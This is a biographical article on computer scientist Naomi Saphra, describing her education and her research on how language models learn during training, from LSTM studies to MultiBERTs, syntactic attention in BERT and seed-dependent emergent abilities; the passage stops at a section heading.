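# Naomi Saphra: career and research on how language models learn

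## Education and the Edinburgh doctorate, to 2021

Naomi Saphra is a computer scientist who studies how language models change during training and what those changes reveal about why the models work. She graduated from Carnegie Mellon University in 2013, then earned a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University in 2015 and a PhD at the University of Edinburgh in 2021. She was a postdoctoral researcher with Kyunghyun Cho at New York University until 2023, when she became a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute. John (2026), in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*, gave 30 June 2026 as the fellowship's last day and 1 July as the start of an assistant professorship at Boston University. The earlier dates come from Saphra's curriculum vitae, and her Boston University faculty profile, *Naomi Saphra*, names the same institutions.

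### How a language model trains

A language model estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. Older models did this using counts of how often each short sequence of words occurred in a large body of writing. The models Saphra studies are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

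The network's weights start out random. During training, the network reads a batch of text and predicts each next word, and a formula turns its mistakes into a single number, the loss. The less probability the network gave to the actual next words, the higher the loss. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then calculates how to change each weight to reduce the loss on that batch (this set of directions and sizes is the gradient) and moves each weight a small step. This cycle repeats many times. "Stochastic" refers to the random selection of text for each batch.

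Researchers can save a copy of the model partway through training, called a checkpoint, and examine it later. They can also repeat the training with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Different seeds produce different models, even with identical data and code. Those models may also differ in generalization, which is how they behave on inputs unlike their training data. A model that has only memorized its training text can have a low loss on that text and still fail on a new sentence.

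A model's loss, internal structure or ability can change gradually during training, but sometimes it changes suddenly, which researchers call a phase transition or breakthrough. Saphra's field, training dynamics, covers both kinds of change. It overlaps with interpretability, the research into what happens inside trained models, though when Saphra began the doctorate, most interpretability researchers studied models only after training had finished.

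### From social media text to training dynamics

At Carnegie Mellon, Saphra worked as an undergraduate research assistant to Chris Dyer and Noah Smith from 2010 to 2013, analyzing informal text from social media. Neural networks handled this text poorly because people write in so many different ways online. A natural remedy is to train the network first on tidier text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and add the messy text once it has learned the basic structure. But in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra said that a simple task early in training turns out to be "poison when you try to scale up". The network settles on easy solutions, starts memorizing the exceptions, and may then generalize poorly. Saphra became interested in the training process because what happens early could matter so much in some cases and hardly at all in others.

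Illness also shaped Saphra's choice of research topic. She began the doctorate at Johns Hopkins under Adam Lopez and followed when Lopez moved to Edinburgh. In *Naomi Saphra*, a profile by the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, she recalls losing the ability to type during that move and taking long medical leave to learn to dictate code. A neurological disease had left her unable to type or write by hand. Dictation was slow, and she knew that people who could type would publish before her if they worked on the same questions. So she picked questions nobody was racing to answer, including the training dynamics of language models.

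These recollections date from years later, but the publications are consistent with them. In 2016 Saphra and Lopez were still writing about informal language, using Urban Dictionary to evaluate how networks represent slang; their first paper on training dynamics dates from 2018. In the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (Saphra, 2021), Saphra thanks two developers of dictation software, Ryan Hileman and Ben Meyer, and the colleagues who arranged a private office where she could talk to a computer all day. She also thanks Lopez for years of support when it was uncertain whether she would write code again. Edinburgh's archive record of the thesis lists Timothy Hospedales as another adviser.

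### The thesis and the study of child language

Saphra's main claim in the thesis is that explaining why language models perform so well requires analyzing how they train. The argument is based on inductive bias, the assumptions that a learning procedure adds to its data. A finite body of text cannot fully determine how a model should handle a sentence it has not seen, so the model also relies on these assumptions, which come from its architecture (the layout of the network), its objective and its optimization algorithm. Engineers chose these parts to suit one another, which makes them hard to separate, so Saphra studies the learning process as a whole.

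Linguists have faced a similar problem for decades in asking whether people have an inborn bias toward linguistic structure or learn language with general-purpose machinery and a great deal of exposure. Studying adults cannot settle the question, because they have already had a lifetime of exposure to language. Linguists therefore study children, and Saphra proposes that researchers likewise study networks while they are learning.

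The parallel with child-language research is only in strategy. Saphra does not treat networks as models of the human mind, and she avoids directly borrowing the methods used to study children. She also has better access to what she studies, because a computer scientist can record every neuron in a network and train it on an invented language, neither of which anyone can do with a child.

The thesis contains three papers, all written with Lopez. Saphra states that she conceived and implemented the ideas, while Lopez challenged them and demanded more specific claims and stronger evidence. All three papers concern the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. This summary, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers that the network uses to predict the next word. An LSTM has no built-in rules of grammar,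 but researchers had found signs of grammar inside trained ones. By 2021 another architecture, the Transformer, already dominated the field, so the thesis's results may not apply to the models people use now.

### Parts of speech early, topic late

At the time, researchers looking for grammar inside a network usually used a diagnostic classifier, a small model that takes the network's internal numbers as input and tries to predict, say, whether a word is a noun. If it succeeded, they concluded that the network encoded parts of speech. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, tried this on an LSTM throughout its training. The classifier's scores stayed nearly flat, although the language model was changing a great deal. A classifier can score well just by memorizing which label each word usually has. Saphra and Lopez judged the method useless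 for studying training and looked for another.

They instead trained separate networks, called taggers, solely to predict labels for words, then measured how closely the language model resembled each tagger. If a language model has learned to represent parts of speech, it should somewhat resemble a tagger trained only to predict them.

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron does not work, because the twelfth neuron in one has no particular relation to the twelfth in the other. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), from Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, gets around this by comparing whole layers:

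1. Run both networks over the same text and record the numbers that each layer produces at every word.
2. Discard the minor directions of variation in each record, which are mostly noise. Saphra and Lopez kept enough directions to preserve 99% of the variance.
3. Find a weighted combination of neurons in one layer and a weighted combination in the other that rise and fall together as closely as possible, and note their correlation. Then find the next such pair, and so on.
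4. Average the correlations. A score of 0 means that the layers have nothing in common, and 1 means that they encode the same information.

Saphra and Lopez trained the language model, a two-layer LSTM, for 50 passes over more than 227 million words of English Wikipedia. After each pass, they compared it with the finished taggers. Some taggers predicted the next word's part of speech, and others predicted its semantic category. The topic tagger predicted which of 100 Wikipedia articles the text came from, so every word in an article about pets carried the label "pets". Part of speech depends mostly on neighboring words, while topic is a property of the whole document.

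To learn what counts as a high score, they compared the language model with a second one that differed only in its random starting weights. Even these two models scored only about 0.64, which became the practical ceiling. They trained taggers on randomly shuffled labels to set a floor.

In the recurrent layers, which carry the running summary, similarity to the part-of-speech tagger was highest and came early. The semantic taggers scored lower. Topic ranked last and was the slowest to stabilize. For a while its score was below even the shuffled-label floor, as if the model had discarded the context that identifies a document and only later recovered it. The embedding layer, which represents each word in isolation, closely resembled the taggers' embedding layers at first and then grew less like them, presumably because some easy facts about words help with any language task and the model learns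 specialized ones later. The first recurrent layer also lost similarity to the taggers before regaining it. Saphra and Lopez noted that this pattern recalls the information bottleneck hypothesis, a disputed theory that a network first takes in its input broadly and then compresses it to what the task requires.

This was the first close study of how a neural language model acquires linguistic structure. The ordering it found is fairly clear, but how far it applies to language models in general is less certain. The main curves follow one model. The text for the part-of-speech and topic taggers came from the language model's own training data, which may have raised their scores. When the taggers labeled the word just read instead of the next one, coarse part of speech no longer consistently ranked highest.

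The study also left the mechanism open. Saphra and Lopez raised two possibilities: a network might use the grammar it learned early as scaffolding for meaning, or the easy grammatical signal might dominate the gradient and hold back rarer, more ambiguous features. Their next study tested the scaffolding idea.

### Long patterns from short ones

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, needed a way to tell when a network treats two words as a unit. Consider "a slice of cake" and "a piece of cake". The meaning of the former is more or less the sum of its words, while the idiom, meaning an easy task, is not. They built their measure on contextual decomposition, an existing technique that estimates how much of an LSTM's hidden state comes from a chosen set of words. Write h(A) for the contribution of one set of words, h(B) for the contribution of another, and h(A, B) for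 the contribution of both taken together. The decompositional interdependence of A and B is then

DI(A, B) = ‖h(A, B) − (h(A) + h(B))‖ / ‖h(A, B)‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. If the two sets contribute independently, the joint contribution equals the sum and DI is zero. The more the network mixes them together, the higher it goes.

On English text, DI followed syntax. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", the word "trick" is one grammatical link away from "questions" and four away from "the". Among pairs of words equally far apart in the sentence, those separated by fewer links had higher DI on average. This held for both function words and content words. So a plain LSTM was combining words roughly according to their grammatical links.

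To find out how training produces such a model, Saphra and Lopez invented a language they fully controlled. The data consisted of a million tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of a thousand symbols, with one rule added. A special opening symbol predicted a special closing symbol a fixed number of places later, as "either" predicts "or". They called the symbols in between the scaffold. In one version of the data, the scaffolds occurred only between the opening and closing symbols. In the other, each scaffold also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, so that the network could learn it as a familiar phrase before it learned the rule.

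A network that builds long patterns out of short ones should behave differently in the two versions, and this one did. It learned to predict the closing symbol faster with familiar scaffolds. But when Saphra and Lopez tested it with random symbols in the middle, it failed however long it trained. It seemed to have memorized whole strings without learning that "either" predicts "or".

Contextual decomposition, which isolated the contribution of the opening symbol, showed that the network trained with familiar scaffolds had in fact learned the link between the opening and closing symbols, and had learned it sooner than the network with unfamiliar scaffolds. Its predictions suffered because the opening symbol and the scaffold had become entangled. Its confidence in the closing symbol rose with each further symbol of the familiar phrase, whereas the other network was confident from the opening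 symbol alone. DI between the opening symbol and the scaffold was also much higher with familiar phrases and kept rising during training.

The entanglement is more important evidence than the difference in speed, which has a more mundane explanation. An unfamiliar scaffold produces large prediction errors, and these can swamp the learning signal that has to travel back from "or" to "either". The network also could not have been using the scaffold itself as a clue, because a phrase that appears a thousand times outside the rule is a poor predictor of the closing symbol. Saphra and Lopez concluded that LSTMs learn bottom-up, using phrases they have already learned to build longer relations.

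Their result has limits, some of which they stated themselves. The scaffolds were random strings, which an LSTM can predict only by memorizing them, while real phrases are predictable because language has structure. An LSTM may handle the two differently. Contextual decomposition is also an approximation, and DI depends on its weakest part, the division of credit between words that interact. Later evidence on the order of learning extends well beyond LSTMs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes models of different kinds and sizes whose predictions come to match the statistics of longer and longer word sequences during training. This supports the claim that models learn short patterns before long ones, but it does not show the more interesting claim that the long patterns grow out of the short ones.

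Curriculum learning, the practice of training on easy examples before hard ones, assumes that simple patterns help a model learn complex ones. In the invented language, simple patterns did help the model learn the complex rule sooner, but the version it learned did not transfer to new material. Saphra and Lopez suggested that sentence length and grammatical depth may be poor guides for ordering training data.

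The remaining paper in the thesis concerns sparsity, the degree to which a few neurons carry most of the activity or the gradient. Saphra found that gradients for frequent function words such as "the" were concentrated from early on and soon stabilized, while those for frequent content words kept becoming more concentrated throughout training. She interpreted this as a possible shift from learning basic syntax to learning vocabulary, with the model again learning the most local and regular material first.

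### MultiBERTs

Saphra's doctoral studies relied on a handful of training runs, as nearly everyone's did. Her next project addressed that weakness. In winter 2020 she was a research intern at Google in New York, hosted by Dipanjan Das, and the internship very probably led to her work on *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021). She and Das are among the paper's twelve authors, who credit some of the work to a Google internship, and in her thesis she thanks four of them as mentors and collaborators at the company.

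BERT is a masked language model, which learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence. By 2021 thousands of papers had reported on its behavior, most of them based on a single published copy. Training was expensive, and reusing one copy made experiments cheap and easy to compare. But a fact about one copy may be an accident of its random seed. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, one particular set of weights, from the procedure that produced it. Most researchers want to draw conclusions about the procedure, and a single artifact gives them only one sample of what it produces.

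So they trained BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data, and released all 25 models. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips. For five of the runs, they also released 28 checkpoints each, 140 in all, saved during training so that others could study how the models learned. They cited the SVCCA study among the work that motivated releasing the checkpoints.

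Their main example shows how badly a single model can mislead. They built systems on top of each BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between a system's tendency to link an occupation with men or women and the real share of men and women in that job. Accuracy hardly varied from seed to seed, at around 62.6%. The bias score ran from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with one copy of BERT could have reported almost no gender bias or a great deal of it, and in either case would have been describing the luck of the draw. (Some of the spread came from training the pronoun systems, but BERT's own seed contributed a large part.)

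Having many seeds also lets researchers test a remedy properly. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models further on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and because they could compare each model with its earlier self, they could be confident that the drop was real (p = 0.001). They then trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text, and the average was a little lower still, at 0.192. To test whether this extra gain was significant, they used their own statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples and records how much the result varies. With both resampled, the gain was not significant (p = 0.132). When they resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the same gain appeared significant (p = 0.005).

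## New York University with Kyunghyun Cho, 2021 to 2023

Saphra joined New York University (NYU) in 2021 as a postdoctoral researcher supervised by Kyunghyun Cho, who co-wrote all three of the studies below. Angelica Chen and Michael Hu, both at NYU, led one each. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, whom NYU lists as a faculty fellow from 2022 to 2024, co-wrote Chen's. According to her curriculum vitae, Saphra also consulted in 2022 for the AI company MosaicML, where she regularly advised a team trying to improve the efficiency of pretraining, the long first stage of training, which uses general text. Matthew Leavitt, another of Chen's co-authors, worked at MosaicML at the time.

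Some of Saphra's NYU work came out after she moved to Harvard. Chen posted the study of sudden drops in September 2023 and presented it in May 2024 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Saphra's affiliation on the paper is Harvard, but she did most of her work on it at NYU.

### Averaging the weights of two models

The MultiBERTs had shown that models trained in the same way can behave very differently, but not where the differences come from. One way to look for an answer is to average two models of the same design, weight by weight. If θ_A and θ_B are their lists of weights, the mixtures are

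θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

for every α between 0 and 1. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Changing α from 0 to 1 then means walking in a straight line from one finished model to the other. If the loss stays low all the way, the models lie in the same basin. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them.

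Earlier research on image classifiers had suggested that models fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) from the same pretrained network end up in the same basin. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that this is often untrue of text models. Their main set was 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer.

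For each pair of models, they measured the loss at intervals of one tenth along the line. The height of a barrier between two points is

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂))]

where L is the loss. This is the furthest that the loss of a mixture rises above the same mixture of the two losses. They then took the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, which they named the convexity gap, and used it as the distance between the two models for sorting them into groups.

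The models split into a group of 12 and a group of 88. The groups performed almost equally on ordinary test sentences, with average accuracies of 83.9% and 84.4%. Juneja and colleagues then tested them on tricky pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". On pairs like the second, where the conclusion does not follow, the small group was right 9.6% of the time and the large group 30.1%.

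The two groups differed mostly in which wrong rule they applied to new sentences. The small group treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. The large group paid more attention to grammar, but it accepted any complete grammatical piece of the original sentence as true, which is like concluding "The dog barked" from "If the dog barked, the cat ran". Juneja and colleagues call the large group "generalizing", but that overstates its performance, since random guessing would get half of the trick questions right.

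Models also seem to settle into a group fairly early. Juneja and colleagues compared another 100 models, trained to spot duplicate questions, at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the border between groups sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those near the center of either group became more firmly settled, and more training would not have moved them out. It may therefore be possible to predict a model's shortcuts before training ends. The convexity gap is convenient for this because it can also be measured on the training data alone.

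The evidence beyond the main task is weaker. Among the duplicate-question models, the groups differed more clearly on ordinary questions than on scrambled ones, so their split may reflect general quality rather than a choice of rule. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models stood apart. RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, formed no clear groups. The simple distance between two models' weights also predicted behavior well, so the barriers may not be what matters most. Still, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues supported the basic link in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), which showed that models with no low-loss straight line between them rely on different mechanisms.

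### Sudden drops in the loss

Comparing finished models can't show what made them different. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of Saphra's NYU years, follows one internal structure from its first appearance and then interferes with it. The study again used BERT, a Transformer with many attention heads, which are small components that set how much each word's representation draws on every other word. In a trained BERT, some heads specialize in grammar. When the model predicts the missing word "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may focus on the adjective "ugly" and another on the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure, or SAS.

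To measure it, they note which word each head links most strongly to a given word. For each grammatical relation, such as adjective to noun, they pick the head that most often links the correct pair of words. The score is the share of words whose grammatical parent these heads identify. A separate test, BLiMP, measures grammatical ability by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs.

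There were good reasons to doubt that SAS matters. Other researchers had observed it in finished models and had shown that removing the specialized heads does more damage than removing others, but neither finding showed that models need SAS to learn well. A structure can be a useless side effect of training. It can also be left over from an early stage and so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does harm, even though a network without it could have learned just as well. (Saphra made a broader version of this argument in the essay "Interpretability Creationism".) And across the 25 MultiBERTs, models with more SAS had neither lower loss nor better grammar.

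Chen and colleagues trained BERT from scratch with three seeds. To find sudden changes in a measurement f, they looked for the training step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the point where the curve bends upward most sharply over a window of Δ steps. In all three runs the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the drop had two parts. SAS shot up first and then leveled off. The loss kept falling, and only then did the BLiMP score jump.

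The representations also grew simpler before the first jump, more complex between the two jumps, and then simpler again. Chen and colleagues connect this with the information bottleneck hypothesis that Saphra and Lopez had mentioned in 2018. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong can make gradual progress look abrupt, so they also tried continuous scores, and the jumps remained.

So structure came before ability. That order alone proves little, because general progress in training could produce both, one slightly later than the other. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to

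L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

where L_MLM is BERT's usual loss and γ is the strongest attention that any head places between two grammatically linked words, summed over all such pairs. A positive λ penalizes SAS and a negative λ rewards it. The results below are averages over three seeds, and guessing would score 50% on BLiMP.

| Treatment of SAS | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
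|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalized for first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Models that could not form SAS never showed the sudden improvement in grammar. They still scored well above chance, so they had learned some grammar by other means. More training did not help them catch up. Rewarding SAS gave no clear gain in grammar and made the model much worse at predicting words. BERT seems to need some SAS, but training it to form more interferes with learning other things.

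Penalizing SAS showed that something else had been competing with it, because the loss then had a separate early drop at around 6,000 steps. These models seemed to rely on words from across the whole passage and to pay less attention to the nearest ones. This suggested that ordinary BERT settles on grammatical attention too soon, and that briefly suppressing it might let the model learn something useful first.

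When Chen and colleagues suppressed SAS for the first 3,000 steps and then lifted the penalty, SAS appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. Lifting the penalty during the competing strategy's own sudden drop instead produced the worst models, and with long suppression the jump in SAS never came.

The benefit was only a 0.02 difference in loss, with no significant gain on BLiMP, and it was gone by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues had also picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, which tends to make the benefit look larger. Easy early solutions drew Saphra to the subject, but this one only slowed the model's learning and did no lasting harm.

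The case that SAS matters for grammar is much stronger. The models in each comparison had the same architecture and training text, but differed in whether and when they could form SAS. When Chen and colleagues moved the jump in SAS earlier or later, the jump in grammar still came after it. A shared cause with its own timing would not produce that pattern. Intervening during training also avoids a problem with removing heads from a finished model, which has no chance to learn another way. Here the network had that chance and still did not fully recover.

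The intervention may still have changed more than SAS. Words linked by grammar are often adjacent, so penalizing attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause may be a closely related structure. Three seeds is also a small sample, given how much the MultiBERTs varied. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) does support the idea that attention can hold a model back. It studies small Transformers on other tasks and identifies slow learning of attention patterns as a key bottleneck before sudden improvements.

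### A map of training runs

Chen and colleagues knew which structure to watch. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted a method that would find the important stages of training without that knowledge and show how those stages differ between random seeds.

They computed 14 simple statistics for each checkpoint, such as the overall size of the weights and their average and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool that treats a sequence of measurements as the product of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical measurements, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Fitting the model to many training runs gives an estimate of the typical measurements for each state and of which state each checkpoint belongs to. The states can then be drawn as points on a map, with arrows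 for the moves between them, so that each training run is a path.

Some runs take a longer path than others. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if it meets two conditions:

- Some runs reach good accuracy without ever visiting it.
- Runs that spend more of their time in it take longer to get there, according to a linear regression.

Their clearest example is a small Transformer learning to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This task is known for grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time and then suddenly gets them right. Across 40 random seeds, some runs succeeded thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. The fastest went straight from the starting state to the low-loss state, while slower ones took one or two detours. On the direct path, the weights shrank moderately. Runs whose weights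 shrank much less or much more took longer.

Time spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long these runs took. Part of that relationship is automatic, because a run that reaches the final state late must have spent longer in the earlier ones. The regression describes finished runs and cannot forecast new ones.

All 40 runs of a standard image classifier, by contrast, followed a single path. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalization and residual connections, two components that steady training, the path split into two branches. Runs on the slow branch needed about 7,260 steps on average, compared with 3,530 on the fast one. For the addition task, they did the reverse, adding a normalization step and using smaller batches. The detours vanished and the network learned about 30 times faster. So the branches, and much of the long delay in grokking, came from how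 researchers had set up the training rather than the task.

That result is also a reason to be cautious about *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Chen and colleagues concede that BERT's abrupt changes might disappear with a better architecture and optimizer.

Researchers using the method still have to choose the statistics, and training a very large model dozens of times is too expensive for most of them. An early version also ranked the importance of the statistics incorrectly, until a reader, Nguyen Hung Quang, pointed out the error and suggested a fix. For language models, the evidence comes from only the five MultiBERTs with published checkpoints. Their average weight rose at first in some runs and fell in others, then reached about the same value in all five. The loss curves looked alike throughout. Hu and colleagues suggest that the early differences in weight might be connected to the differences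 in bias among the finished models, but five runs are too few to test this.

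## The Kempner Institute and the move to Boston University, from 2023

In 2023 Saphra became one of the first eight research fellows of Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. According to Harvard University's *Announcing 2023 Kempner Institute research fellows*, fellows would receive a salary, research funds, office space and mentorship for up to three years. They set their own research agenda, though the institute strongly encouraged them to work across fields and with other people at Harvard. When the fellowship ended on 30 June 2026, John quoted Saphra as saying it had given her "a dizzying level of intellectual freedom in research".

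David Alvarez-Melis, a computer scientist at Harvard, co-wrote four of the six studies below. Sham Kakade, also at Harvard, worked on the study of sudden gains as models get larger, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI was the senior author of a large release of training runs. Students led much of the work. Tian Qin led the study of grammar, Rosie Zhao and Qin led the one on model size, and Sara Kangaslahti led the one on loss curves. Victoria Li led a test of whether interpretation predicts a model's behavior.

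Most of this research is about how training runs vary when only the random seed changes, and what happens during training that a smooth loss curve doesn't show.

### Grammatical rules and word-order shortcuts

At NYU, Saphra and her colleagues had found that BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds fell into groups that applied different wrong rules to new sentences. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis looked for the cause of such splits in the training data.

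They trained small Transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. English speakers do this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn that grammatical rule or the shortcut of moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The shortcut turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The rule and the shortcut give the same answer for every question in the training data. The final test used only sentences for which they differ, so a model that always follows the rule scores 100% and one that always takes the shortcut scores 0%.

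The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the structure of these statements determined whether the models learned the grammatical rule. Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 random seeds on each of several versions of the data. All 50 failed to learn the rule when none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in the unicorn sentence, but the models strongly favored the rule when every copied statement had one. All the models were perfect on ordinary test sentences, so testing on those sentences could not reveal the difference.

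Linguists call this structure center embedding and have long argued that it matters for how children acquire grammar. If extra clauses come only at the end of a sentence, the verb directly follows its subject, and a model can predict the verb from the previous word. A clause in the middle can be any length, so the model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject. The same pattern appeared in a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. Most seeds did badly on the final test when 5% of the training sentences had center embedding, and most succeeded when the share reached half.

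Results varied most between random seeds when some of the training data favored the shortcut and some favored the alternative. Qin and colleagues tested each run every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes in accuracy. In some runs, accuracy on the final test swung up and down throughout training, even though the loss and the accuracy on ordinary sentences were steady. All the runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy on that test. The mix of data determined how likely each result was. When a tenth of the copied statements favored the shortcut, some settled runs ended at 100% and others at 0%, depending on the seed.

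The number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements also affected the results. With fewer than 5, models trained steadily and memorized the structures, but followed neither rule on new structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, models reliably learned the grammatical rule, as long as the statements had center embedding.

These models had a vocabulary of 72 words and were trained on sentences generated from a simplified grammar, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to ordinary language models. The two groups are also clear only when the unstable runs are excluded. But unlike the BERT work, the study offers a way to make seeds agree or disagree by changing the data.

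### Sudden gains with size

As language models get bigger, their loss usually falls smoothly, but their scores on particular tests sometimes jump. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if they were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers.

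Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer with every digit correct. If errors are independent, a model that gets 70% of digits right will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. That rises to 35% when it gets 90% of digits right, and to 90% when it gets 99% right. The score jumps even though the model improves steadily, and scoring each digit separately removes the jump.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (earlier titled *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*). Researchers usually train only one model at each size. If models of the same size fall into two groups, those that have learned a skill and those that haven't, a jump in performance between sizes may just mean that larger models are more likely to learn the skill.

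In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains 100 models at each of four sizes, and every model scores either 10% or 90%.

| Model size (invented) | Successful runs out of 100 | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20 | 26% | 10% |
| Second | 40 | 42% | 10% |
| Third | 60 | 58% | 90% |
| Largest | 80 | 74% | 90% |

The average rises by 16 points each time, though no model scores near 42% or 58%. The most common score jumps from 10% to 90%. Someone who trained one model at each size would have about a 90% chance of seeing a jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend on luck.

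Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small Transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit ones. They trained models of each size with 200 random seeds. As the models grew, the most common accuracy rose sharply, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a real minimum size. Models with one layer never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher who tried one seed at the minimum could easily have concluded that the model was too small.

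To check whether the scoring had created the two groups, they needed a measure with no threshold. For each problem they took the highest loss on any symbol in the answer, then averaged over all the problems:

error = (1/|X|) Σ max_i L(x_i)

where X is the set of test problems and L(x_i) is the loss on the i-th symbol of problem x. This number changes smoothly if the losses do, so it can't produce a jump by itself. The runs still formed two groups.

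Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained 80 copies on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, some copies scored near zero and the others scored 25% or more. When the share exceeded 20%, every copy scored about 25% or higher. The loss on exam questions also split into groups (p < 0.001), but the ordinary training loss did not.

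This is weaker evidence than the addition results. Guessing gets 25% on a four-choice exam, so the groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to reply in the required format. The copies also shared nearly all their earlier training, which makes them a poor substitute for independent runs.

The two explanations are more compatible than they appear in the debate. Zhao and colleagues accept that a harsh metric can create an artificial jump. They also point out that, by Schaeffer's count, 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent under better metrics. Their experiments show that such jumps can be real and can come from luck as much as from model size. The experiments don't show how many of the well-known jumps in large models have this cause. Finding out would take many full training runs at each size.

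*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-authored, offers one explanation for why larger models are more likely to learn rare tasks. In a small model, training on common tasks overwrites whatever the model learned from its last example of a rare one. A larger model has room to learn the common tasks almost completely. Their gradients then become weak, so progress on the rare task survives until the next example.

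Huang and colleagues worked this out for a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks. Each feature of a task has a utility

u = πλ

where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving it. A network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, so rare tasks and those needing many features lose out. They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks inserted at controlled rates, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. The theory gives each rare feature a threshold size. It therefore explains the effect of size better than it explains why two seeds of the same size differ.

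Full training runs can also be consistent across seeds. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 checkpoints. Accuracy and the timing of learning varied little between seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the loss spiked. But models trained from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions, even when their overall scores were similar. Ten seeds may be too few to reveal a rare second group of runs, and on the hardest tests no model did better than chance.

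### What a smooth loss curve hides

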